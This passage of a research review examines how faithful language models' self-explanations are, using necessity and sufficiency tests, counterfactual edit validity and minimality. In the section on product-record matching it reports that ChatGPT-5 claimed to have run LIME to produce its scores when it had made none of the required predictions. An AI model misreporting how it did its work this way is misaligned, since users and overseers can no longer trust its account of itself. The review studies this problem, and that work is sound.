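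| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Scoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of cited order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of cited order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would have an average correlation of zero, so the cited order carries some information. With only three factors, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.5. Across settings, the correlation ranges from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 (risk, necessity) to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (risk, sufficiency). GPT-5.4 accounts for half the weight in every average, and counting it only once would lower the advisor task's sufficiency correlation from 0.354 to about 0.30 and change the other three by less than 0.02.

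Three trials allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so ties are common. When all three cited factors have the same score, the correlation is undefined, and Pawar and colleagues exclude the response. This removes cases like that of the 64-year-old client, in which several redundant factors all score zero on necessity.

No single ranking of the cited factors could do well on both necessity and sufficiency. The two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. The prompt mentioned both criteria without saying how to combine them.

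### How serious the omissions are

An omission rate of almost 58% is less bad than it sounds, because omissions are hard to avoid in this task. If all 18 fields had different scores, a model would have to name exactly the top three, which is only one of the 816 possible sets of three. The risk task is much easier, since a prompt contains at most four risks and the model names three.

Random changes in the answers also favor the uncited fields, because the comparison uses the highest of their 15 scores. If 2% of answers changed at random and independently, at least one of those fields would score above zero for about 60% of clients (1 − 0.98⁴⁵), enough to outscore a cited field with a score of zero. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often the recommendation changes when the profile stays the same.

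Still, chance can't explain most of the omissions. In the advisor task, the best uncited field had an average necessity score of 0.698, far above what a few random changes would produce. The fields cited first, second and third averaged 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482. On sufficiency, the best uncited field averaged 0.492, higher than any of the three.

The cited fields did better as a group. The three cited fields had an average necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three best uncited fields, and the two groups were almost equal on sufficiency (0.264 and 0.261). This is a respectable result because the researchers chose the uncited fields for their high scores. Readers of these explanations can reasonably assume that the cited fields mattered, but not that the other fields mattered less.

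Asking for a longer list did not solve this. In a small pilot, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every available factor for 40 inputs per task. Average necessity in the advisor task fell from 0.359 at rank 3 to 0.208 at rank 4, so the ranking was sensible on average. Yet in 55.0% of responses, at least one factor below rank 3 had higher necessity than the least necessary of the top three.

Outsiders can't repeat the study, because BNY's researchers built the synthetic records from proprietary schemas and have not released them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the requests and risky segments and was also one of the models tested, so the risk task may have been easier or harder for it than for the other models.

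### More reasoning, fewer omissions

GPT-5.4 is the only model in the study that the researchers ran at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Omissions, advisor task | Omissions, risk task | Order vs necessity, advisor task | Order vs sufficiency, advisor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
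| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

An omission is a response in which an uncited factor had a higher sufficiency score than the weakest cited one. Omissions fell with each increase in reasoning effort in both tasks. The order of the cited factors improved when the model began to reason, but did not improve steadily with more effort. In the risk task, the correlations for necessity and sufficiency were both lower at high effort (0.356 and 0.480) than with no reasoning (0.414 and 0.524).

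Reasoning may reduce omissions by helping GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite, or by changing its decisions. If reasoning makes the model weigh more of the profile, fewer single fields will be enough to preserve a recommendation, and more sufficiency scores will be zero. An omission requires an uncited factor to score strictly higher, so omissions would then become rarer even if the model cited the same fields. The paper averages the sufficiency scores over all eight settings, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

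The Claude models also show that choosing factors and ordering them are separate skills. In the advisor task, Opus 4.6 left out a stronger field less often than Sonnet 5, on both necessity (51% against 64%) and sufficiency (52% against 76%). But Sonnet 5 ordered its cited fields better, with a correlation of 0.445 against 0.178 for Opus 4.6 when the researchers averaged each field's necessity and sufficiency scores.

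### What to put in place of the old value

The necessity score depends on how far the tester moves the factor. Pawar and colleagues compared three kinds of change on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5:

| Change | Client's age band | Risky segment |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite value | The band equally far from the other end of the list | A segment from a contrasting risk category |
| Blanking | [UNKNOWN] | Deleted |
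| Similar value | A neighbouring band | Another wording of the same risk |

In the advisor task, replacing a field's value with an opposite one gave average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the fields cited first, second and third. Blanking the field gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. The scores fall in the same order, so either method supports the same conclusion about the ranking, but necessity scores can't be compared between studies that changed the input differently.

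The researchers preferred opposite values for client profiles because these keep the record complete. They worried that [UNKNOWN] might itself affect the recommendation. That concern applies even more to their sufficiency test, which puts [UNKNOWN] into 17 of the 18 fields.

The "opposite" value is sometimes close to the original. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program replaces x with 11 − x, so a client who rates the importance of a retirement plan at 1 moves to 10, but one who rates it at 5 moves only to 6. In a list with an odd number of bands, the middle band would not change at all. The test is therefore much weaker for values near the middle, and a field may seem unnecessary only because its value barely changed. Moving every value to the farther end of its scale would avoid this.

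Changing a field to a similar value instead tests how sensitive the decision is to a small change. On a separate set of profiles, using similar values lowered the average score of the first-cited field from 0.573 to 0.412. Even a small change to that field therefore often led to a different advisor, which suggests that many of these choices were close.

In the risk task, similar values work almost as a control, because a reworded harmful request is still harmful and its risk score should stay the same. The score changed about 31% of the time, with nearly the same rate for the first, second and third cited risks (0.311, 0.331 and 0.307). Any one-point move counts as a change, which probably explains much of this. In the main experiment, deleting the third-cited risk changed the score only 22.4% of the time on average. The two figures cover different sets of models, but some of the measured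 necessity may have come from changes in wording or length. Counting only changes of two points or more would reduce this effect.

### Patterns across many records

A model's explanations can be right on average and wrong about individual cases. In the advisor task, the fields that models cited most often were also the most influential overall, with a correlation of 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. Financial goals, age and investible assets were both frequently cited and influential. As with stability, a model could score well on this measure by citing the same three fields for every client.

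Agreement was weaker for the eight kinds of risk (0.690 and 0.500). Models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more. Someone who monitored only the cited risks would overestimate how much jailbreak attempts were raising the scores.

Hotel recommendations show a similar pattern. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares how often models mentioned each attribute in their reasons with how much it affected their choices and finds rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence.

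Two other studies of tables are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues removed a column from every row, ranked the columns by how far accuracy fell, and compared that ranking with the model's own. Across nine models and 15 datasets, the two rankings often differed, even where the answers were accurate. But a column can influence answers without changing accuracy. If removing it turns ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers changed.

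In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models whether each field in three financial datasets would push a prediction up, down or neither way. They compared the replies with directions calculated using SHAP, which took about 440 calls for a single loan application. Average agreement ranged from 25.0% to 57.2% across models and prompts, while guessing would have scored 33%. However, the prompts gave only the field's name and the task, without a record or decision to explain. Low agreement therefore shows that the models were poor at describing how fields generally affect their predictions, but they might still explain a particular decision better. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the fields' names, such as "cash" or "profit".

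### Matching product records

Teofili and colleagues studied record matching by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets of paired records, such as two shops' listings for a camera. Each model gave an answer, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair meant to reverse the answer. The researchers tried three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

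To test the scores, the researchers removed the top 10% of fields, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the model's F1 score at each step. F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better because it means accuracy fell sooner. To test the edits, the researchers sent the edited pairs back to the model and computed validity, the share that reversed the answer.

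They then ran three external methods that find explanations by altering the records many times and querying the model. CERTA produces both scores and edits, LEMON produces only scores, and MINUN produces only edits. These are the field-level averages over the ten datasets, with the range across the three prompts for self-explanations:

| Model | Area: self-explanation | Area: CERTA | Area: LEMON | Validity: self-explanation | Validity: CERTA | Validity: MINUN |
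|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.71–0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.71–0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.79–0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The external methods did better than the self-explanations throughout, but some of the printed numbers must be wrong. The validity scores for ChatGPT-5 and Llama match to two decimal places in all 30 combinations of dataset and prompt, which is very unlikely for two different models. The external methods' word-level areas for ChatGPT-5 are also identical to their field-level areas for Claude. Copying mistakes seem the most likely cause. The field-level areas for ChatGPT-5 aren't duplicated in this way, and they show a large gap between self-explanations and external methods.

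CERTA's perfect validity is expected because it copies values from another record until the answer changes. It also scores each field by counting how often changing that field was necessary to get a different answer. The comparison therefore shows how much worse a model's explanation is when the model doesn't run such tests, but it doesn't show that a better explanation was available for the same amount of computation.

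The area also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using. A model that makes many mistakes has less accuracy to lose, so its area tends to be smaller. Llama's F1 on the intact camera listings was 0.62, compared with 0.97 for ChatGPT-5. Comparing areas between models is therefore unreliable, although the problem matters less when two methods explain the same model.

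Worked examples usually helped. ChatGPT-5's area fell from 0.23 with the plain request to 0.15 with examples, a statistically significant difference. For Claude, most differences between prompts were not significant. All three models did badly on an artificial dataset with 105 fields per record, where ChatGPT-5's area was at least 0.61 with every prompt. Perhaps the models can't rank over 200 values well in one reply.

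In their preprint, Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5's most common answer was that it had run LIME, but it had made none of the extra predictions that LIME requires. Some of its replies described the values as "illustrative placeholders".

Self-explanations can still save work. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid, ELLMER, that collects the fields a model ranks highest under the three prompts and has an external method test only those. With CERTA, its average field-level areas were 0.03 to 0.06, close to CERTA's own 0.03 to 0.04. The paper reports token savings of up to a factor of ten in one place and ten to a hundred in another. ELLMER starts with half of the fields, and the study doesn't include a version that starts with a random half, so it's unclear how much of its success depends on the model choosing the right ones.

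## Asking for an edit that flips the answer and checking that it does

In a counterfactual test, the model chooses the edit, unlike a test in which a program changes a field in a client's record to a value the tester chose. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, they asked the larger Llama 2 model whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered "no". They then asked it to change at most five words of the candidate's CV so that it would answer "yes". The model replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS", and in a new session it answered "yes" to the edited CV.

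If the edit is faithful, the candidate learns that the degree was the obstacle. Such edits can also expose bias. Madsen and colleagues cite Amazon's 2018 finding that membership of a women's chess club counted against applicants, while membership of a chess club counted in their favor. A model with the same bias might reveal it by deleting the word "women's".

The test has six steps:

1. Classify the original text and record the answer.
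2. Choose a different answer as the target.
3. Ask the model for a small edit that would make it give the target answer.
4. Extract the edited text from the reply.
5. Classify the edited text in a fresh session, using the same prompt as in step 1.
6. Count a pass if the new answer is the target.

The score is

validity = (number of edited texts that get the target answer) / (number of edited texts tested)

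Step 4 is usually easy. Madsen and colleagues found that models often write "Paragraph:" before the edited text or separate it clearly from any commentary. But some replies contain no edited text. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had to discard some that were just a full stop or an exclamation mark.

A program should also search the edited text for the target answer. Suppose a model has to edit a census profile so that it would predict an income above $50,000. It could add the sentence "This person earns $80,000 a year" and change nothing else. The edit would almost certainly flip the prediction, but it wouldn't show which of the person's original details mattered.

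### Reaching the target or only leaving the original answer

When a task has only two possible answers, an edit that changes the model's answer must produce the target answer, but with three or more, the model can change to an answer that isn't the target.

In an invented example, a model labels the financial post "Acme shares jump after record profits" as "bullish". The tester asks for an edit that would make it "bearish", and the model returns "Acme shares steady after profits report". In a fresh session, the model labels the edited post "neutral". The edit changed the label, but not to the one the tester asked for.

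Suppose the tester does this with 100 bullish posts, and the model labels 50 of the edited versions "bearish", 30 "neutral" and 20 "bullish". The validity is 50%, but 80% of the edits changed the answer. A paper that reported 80% as its flip rate would make the same model look much better.

The gap grows with the number of possible answers. If a model ignored the edited text and picked an answer at random, it would get these scores:

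| Possible answers | Leaves the original answer | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% |

In arithmetic, almost any mistake would count as leaving the original answer, so only the target is a serious test.

Some published studies require the edit to produce a specific answer, while others only require the answer to change. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues name a target and require the model to reach it. Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness by whether the edit flips the model's own prediction. Randl and colleagues, in their 2024 study, asked for a version of the text that would "flip your assessment" without naming a target. That request is clear for a film review that is either positive or negative, but for a food recall with six possible hazards, the model can choose any of the other five.

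An open request can still be useful when it doesn't matter which label replaces the original. For example, a food inspector may just want to know what made the model call a recall "biological". A tester can make the request stricter by asking the model to state which new label it expects, removing that statement from the edited text, and then checking whether the model gives the edited text that label.

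Even sentiment tasks may have more than two answers. Madsen and colleagues ask the model to edit a review so that it expresses the opposite sentiment, but their prompt also allows the model to answer "neutral" if its edit only makes a glowing review lukewarm.

Some target labels are also easier to reach than others. A model may only have to delete the good news to make a bullish post neutral, but it has to replace the good news with bad news to make the post bearish. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues draw the target at random, so their scores for three-label tasks average over easy and hard changes. Publishing the score for each pair of original and target labels would show how much the target affects the score.

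### Film reviews compared with stories and short passages

Madsen and colleagues told the models to make as few edits as possible. In their default prompt, they named the target sentiment. In a variant, they asked for an edit after which the sentiment "becomes the opposite of what it currently is", so the model also had to work out the current sentiment.

The counterfactuals of Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently valid only on IMDB, the film review dataset. For the larger Llama 2 model, this is almost the reverse of the results for cited words, where its lists did well on bAbI-1 and RTE but not on IMDB. Falcon's counterfactuals were poor on all four tasks, including IMDB, even though Falcon 40B had stood out at redacting film reviews.

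The difference between the two tests may explain Llama 2's reversal. A redaction has to hide every sign of the reviewer's opinion, but an edit can leave some of the praise in place as long as the new criticism outweighs it. A bAbI-1 paragraph has very little to redact, but an edit has to describe a new sequence of movements, which the model then has to follow correctly. Llama 2 failed to do this after its edit moved Mary to the hallway.

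These results count against calling a model's self-explanations faithful in general. Llama 2 could be reliable about film reviews when asked for an edit but not when asked for a list of words. Madsen and colleagues also conclude that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

### Seven models on six datasets

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Besides the census profiles, film reviews and school mathematics mentioned earlier, they used financial posts labelled bearish, bullish or neutral, and pairs of sentences where the model has to say whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They sampled 250 inputs per class, or 250 problems in all for mathematics. DiscrimEval has only 70 scenarios, each involving a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. Its designers wrote every scenario so that "yes"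 is the desirable answer for that person.

They report three measures. The generation rate is the share of inputs for which the model returned a usable edit. Validity is the share of those edits that reached the target. The third measure is

edit distance = 100 × (number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

They calculate edit distance only for valid counterfactuals, so it doesn't describe the edits that failed.

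Validity depended heavily on the task. These are results for fresh sessions at temperature 0, with the simpler of their two prompts, which doesn't ask the model to name its reasons before editing:

| Dataset | Possible answers | Validity across the models |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | Mostly high |
| FolkTexts (income from census data) | 2 | 0% to 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Positive whole numbers | 0% to 13% |

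FolkTexts and SST2 both have two possible answers, so the number of answers can't explain the difference between them. Most readers would know how to make a film review negative, but it's much less obvious which change to a person's age, job or education would move a particular model's income prediction past $50,000.

The results for six of the models show how much the three measures can vary:

| Model | DiscrimEval: generated | Valid | Edit distance | FolkTexts: generated | Valid | Edit distance |
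|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 33% | 61 | 99% | 6% | 69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 90% | 30 | 100% | 67% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 86% | 32 | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 100% | 84% | 14 | 100% | 53% | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 37% | 27 | 0.2% | 0% | none valid |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 84% | 23 | 100% | 100% | 14 |

Gemma-2-9B's 0% on FolkTexts means very little because it is based on a single edit, which did not flip the answer. The model's main problem was that it returned an edit for only one of the 500 profiles in the sample, a generation rate of 0.2%.

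Llama-3.1-8B's 6% is much better evidence of failure, because the model produced almost 500 edits. Choosing between the two answers at random would have reached the target about half the time, so a score this low suggests that the model mostly kept its original answer. Perhaps it gave nearly every profile the same answer, and few edits could have changed it. Counting how often each answer appeared among the first predictions would test this. The edit distance of 69 comes from the 30 or so edits that worked, which changed so much of the text that the edited profiles may describe different people.

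At the other extreme, Gemma-2-27B reached the target with every profile, and its edits were fairly small. The seventh model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasons before it answers, but its validity on FolkTexts was much lower than Gemma-2-27B's or Mistral-Small-24B's.

In most of the paper's comparisons, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one, although the first version of the paper states that the smaller models tended to do so. Three model families and six datasets give 18 comparisons. The larger model had the higher validity in 12, the smaller in five, and one was a tie. One of those five was Mistral-7B's 86% against the larger model's 84% on DiscrimEval, a difference of one or two scenarios. The abstract of the conference version contains no conclusion about size.

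The revised text also changes the question that validity is supposed to answer, from whether the models predict the target label for the texts they edited to whether the counterfactuals "faithfully reflect the model reasoning". The new question is more ambitious, but the test still measures only whether the prediction matches the target.

### A wrong edit and a wrong sum

The earlier problem about the box of sweets shows how an edit can fail for more than one reason. In the original, jelly beans bring the box to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total:

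2 × (3 × 2 + 2) = 16

To reach the target of 25, the model changed only the first weight, to 3 pounds:

2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22

Its answer to this version was 26, so both the edit and the solution were wrong.

The target of 25 was awkward but reachable. The last step doubles the weight, so changing either jelly-bean weight to another whole number always gives an even answer. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked, since 2 × (3 × 3.5 + 2) = 25. It would have been simpler to keep the original problem and add 9 more pounds of sweets at the end. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues always set the target 1 to 10 above the model's answer, so adding the difference in a final step works for any problem the model solved correctly the first time.

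The edit may not produce the target answer if the model's first answer was wrong. If the model had answered 18 instead of the correct 16, a target of 25 would be 7 higher, but adding 7 pounds would make the correct total 23. The model might still reach 25 by repeating its original mistake, or it might solve the longer problem correctly and fail the test.

Comparing the edited problem's correct answer with the model's answer separates the possible outcomes. With a target of 25, they are:

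| Correct answer to the edited problem | Model's answer | Test result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | Pass | Nothing |
| 25 | 26 | Fail | The solution |
| 22 | 22 | Fail | The edit |
| 22 | 26 | Fail | The edit and the solution |
| 22 | 25 | Pass | The edit and the solution, but the result matches the target |

Validity depends on the answer the model gives, not the correct answer, so the model can pass by making two mistakes, as in the last row. If the model reliably answers 25 to that problem, the edit is an accurate claim about its behaviour. If it answers 25 in only one of ten runs, the pass was luck, so such items need repeat runs.

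A low validity score therefore doesn't show which skill the model lacks. Suppose the target is the correct answer to 40% of a model's edited problems, and the model solves 30% of those. About 12% of its edits will pass, ignoring lucky matches. If the target is correct for only 15% of the edited problems but the model solves 80% of those, about 12% will also pass. Both cases fit the GSM8K scores, but the first model mainly needs better arithmetic, while the second needs to write better problems.

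To find out which applies, the tester can have a person or a reliable program solve the edited problems. The tester can also let the model write out its working. If the model then reaches the target much more often, many of the original failures came from having to answer with only a number. The new score shouldn't replace the original one, because writing out its working may also change the model's answers to the unedited problems.

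### When there is no correct answer to check

For film reviews, a human reader can replace the calculation. If the tester asked for a negative review and the reader finds the edited version positive, the model failed to make the requested edit. If the reader finds it clearly negative but the model still answers "positive", the model misclassified its own edit. The same check works for bAbI-1, where any reader can tell that Mary is in the hallway.

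The census profiles involve no arithmetic for the model to get wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a 40-year-old shop assistant earns less than $50,000. When asked for an edit that would change its prediction, it makes her a shop manager, but in a fresh session it still predicts less than $50,000. The edited person doesn't exist, so there is no true income to check this prediction against. The edit points in a sensible direction, but the model misjudged how much the profile had to change to flip its own prediction.

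Every failed counterfactual is in one sense a misprediction, because the model's edit didn't produce the answer the tester asked for. But a failure on FolkTexts is better evidence of poor self-prediction than a failure on GSM8K, where an edit might fail only because the model made an arithmetic mistake. High validity on film reviews is weak evidence of good self-prediction, because a model can succeed there by imitating how people write negative reviews.

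A model can misjudge its own prediction and still pass the test by changing far more than it needed to. Validity doesn't detect these unnecessary changes, so a separate measure, excess distance, is needed.

### Checking each edit and trying again

In 2024, Randl and colleagues presented counterfactuals as a way to close the gap between the phrases their models cited and how the models actually decided. In their view, counterfactuals can be faithful, informative and easy to verify, and could be an alternative to LIME and SHAP, as long as the tester adapts the prompt to the task and checks each counterfactual for validity.

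In one example, Llama 3 labelled this excerpt negative: "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast. Alas ..." When asked for the most important phrase, it chose the second sentence. In a separate chat, it rewrote that sentence as "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Both explanations identify the same sentence as important, and neither could have influenced the other.

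Randl and colleagues also wanted to compare the edits with explanations that score each part of the text, so they marked every original token that the edit had changed. This works for the sentence about hints but can lose information. If a model changes "I would watch it again" to "I would not watch it again", it has only added a word, so there may be no changed token in the original to mark. A poor score in the comparison could therefore come from the marking rather than the edit.

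The models' accuracy also affects what readers can learn from an edit. On the film excerpts, the two Gemma models had macro-F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.90, but on the food recalls the three models scored only 0.30 to 0.36. When a model classifies recalls this poorly, an edit that changes its answer can still faithfully explain the model's decision, but readers may learn little from it about the hazard in the notice.

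Randl and colleagues were more cautious in *Mind the Gap*, their 2025 study of a wider range of models and tasks. They report that counterfactuals are "not even necessarily valid", meaning some don't change the model's prediction. They address this by generating several candidates at a high temperature and testing each one, which was on average 16 times faster than SHAP in their experiments.

The 2024 study had already advised readers to check every edit, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to in their summaries. But the later paper's wording is more accurate. Asking for a counterfactual doesn't reliably produce a valid one, as the results on FolkTexts and GSM8K also show, so the method is dependable because of the check.

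*Mind the Gap* also introduces a formula for estimating how many attempts a valid counterfactual will take. A simple estimate, for attempts that succeed independently with probability p, is

chance of at least one valid edit in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each edit has a probability p = 0.5 of flipping the answer, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. With p = 0.13, the best validity on GSM8K, it takes 22 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

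This assumes that every input is equally hard. A validity of 50% might mean that the model always produces a valid edit for half the inputs and never does for the rest, so further attempts would not help. For example, a model that labels every recall notice "biological" will never produce a valid edit. The tester should estimate p separately for different inputs where possible, and report how many inputs still had no valid edit after the last attempt.

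Selecting edits in this way also changes what the score means. If the tester keeps generating candidates until one passes, every explanation the user sees will be valid, however poorly the model predicts its own answers. This resembles the older search algorithms, with the model generating candidates and the test filtering them. An edit found this way may be what a rejected loan applicant needs, but the tester still has to report the validity of the first attempt to measure how well the model explains itself.

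More attempts also give edits more chances to pass by luck. If a useless edit has a 2% chance of randomly getting the target answer, 22 useless edits have a 36% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.98²²). Before showing the selected edit to anyone, the tester should have the model classify the edited text again in several new sessions, and keep the edit only if it still gets the target answer.

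## Measuring whether the edit is the smallest that works

An edit can flip the answer in every repeat run and still reveal very little about the decision. Mayne and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to change the details of a house so that it would predict a price above $1,500,000. In 46% of cases, o3 returned the same house, with the highest values the task allows (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors). The edit works, but someone whose house fell just short of the threshold doesn't learn whether one more bathroom would have been enough.

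The smallest edit that flips the answer is more informative than a larger one because it shows where the model's answer changes. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, but would have answered "low risk" at 125. An edit that lowers the pressure to 90 is valid, but a clinician who relied on it would badly overestimate how far the pressure had to fall. An edit to 130 looks precise but is too small, because the model would still answer "high risk".

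### Why edit distance is not enough

Edit distance measures how much an edit changed the input, but not whether a smaller change would have worked. A large edit may be the smallest one that works if the model was very sure of its first answer, and a small edit may be larger than necessary if the input was already close to the model's decision boundary. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to know the smallest edit that would have worked.

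In free text, nobody can try every alternative wording. Kalyvas and colleagues score how close each edited text stays to the original, but warn that a high score doesn't mean the edit is the smallest possible. The smallest edit that changes a model's output might not be useful either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change the output, so the smallest successful edit to a loan application could be a deleted comma, which would explain nothing about the applicant.

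### Asking about every row of a small table

Mayne and colleagues avoid both problems by using tables small enough to test completely. Each dataset contains every combination of a few features:

| Dataset | Question | Features (number of values) | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
| House prices | Is this house worth more than $1,500,000? | Floor area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
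| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11), sex (2), systolic blood pressure (8), total cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

A program turns each row into a short description, and the model answers the question for every row. These answers form a lookup table that shows where the model's decision changes. The model then edits each row to get the opposite answer. The program looks up the edited row to see whether the edit worked, and searches the table for the row closest to the original that has the opposite answer. Because the model's own answers define the boundary, the test doesn't depend on whether the model is right about real incomes or house prices.

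The researchers made the request in two ways. The plain version lists the permitted values and asks the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other option. The second version asks for the smallest change that would do this, one that falls "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". It also defines "smallest" by explaining how the researchers will measure distance.

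Using a lookup table assumes that the model would give the same answer again. This is less safe for o3, which ran at temperature 1, so each answer in its table is a single random draw. If the answer for a row near the original flipped by chance, the program would count that row as the nearest successful edit, and o3's own edit would look more excessive than it was.

### Gower's distance, excess distance and exact match

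To compare a change in age with a change in education, Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (range of feature k), for k = 1 to p

Here p is the number of features. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes of every feature. A change of sex counts as a full-range difference. The appendix also gives a more general formula, but as written it measures similarity, so identical rows would score 1. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the simpler formula above.

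Education has no natural unit, so the researchers number its 24 levels in order and measure distance in steps, up to a maximum of 23. Every step counts equally, so moving from nursery school to kindergarten is the same distance as moving from a bachelor's degree to a master's.

The main measure of minimality subtracts the distance the edit needed to cover from the distance it did cover:

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest row that flips the answer)

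In an invented example, a model predicts that a 25-year-old with a high school diploma earns less than $50,000. The ages in the dataset run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years.

| Row | Age | Education | Distance from original | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | High school diploma | 0 | Below $50,000 |
| Nearest flip | 35 | High school diploma | (10/79 + 0/23)/2 = 0.063 | Above $50,000 |
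| Model's edit | 50 | Bachelor's degree | (25/79 + 5/23)/2 = 0.267 | Above $50,000 |

The excess distance is 0.267 − 0.063 = 0.204. Someone who saw only the model's edit might conclude that this person needed a degree, although the model would have changed its answer for a 35-year-old with the same diploma.

Excess distance is an average over valid edits only. A stricter measure, exact match, is the share of all rows for which the model's edit is as close as the nearest flip. In the example, an edit would count only if it flipped the answer at a distance of 0.063.

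### Large edits that work and small ones that don't

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models. In each cell below, the first figure is validity after the plain request and the second is validity after the request for the smallest edit:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% |
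| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% |
| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% |

These are the excess distances of the valid edits:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.01 |
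| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.01 |
| o3 | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.02 |

After the plain request, almost every edit worked, but most changed the row much more than necessary. On income, o3's average excess of 0.16 is equivalent to changing age by about 26 years more than needed. On heart disease, its excess of 0.50 is equivalent to moving two of the four features across their whole range. Some models also reused the same few values regardless of the original row. Llama often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree when it had to raise someone's predicted income.

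When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the model's prediction. Mean validity on income fell from 97.1% to 36.3%, and it was lower still on house prices (20%) and heart disease (27%).

Exact matches rose from an average of 2.9% after the plain request to 14.9% when the researchers asked for the smallest edit, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. On the income dataset, however, DeepSeek-R1 70B's exact matches fell from 19.7% of rows to 4.2%.

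The tiny excess distances after the second request are weak evidence that the model knows where its decision boundary is. Suppose a model changed the age in every income profile by one year in the right direction. Its edits would work only for people right next to the boundary, and since one year is the smallest change the dataset allows, every edit that worked would be the smallest possible. The model would score perfectly on minimality without knowing where the boundary was. Mayne and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way, saying that small edits worked mainly when the original row was already close to the boundary. They don't report how this one-year rule would score, which would be a useful baseline.

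They describe the pattern as a trade-off between validity and minimality. The task doesn't require this trade-off, because the smallest edit that changes the model's answer is both valid and minimal. It arises when a model doesn't know where its answer will change, since a large edit is then more likely to work than a small one. Even an uncertain model could have done better than these did by going slightly past the point where it guessed its answer would change.

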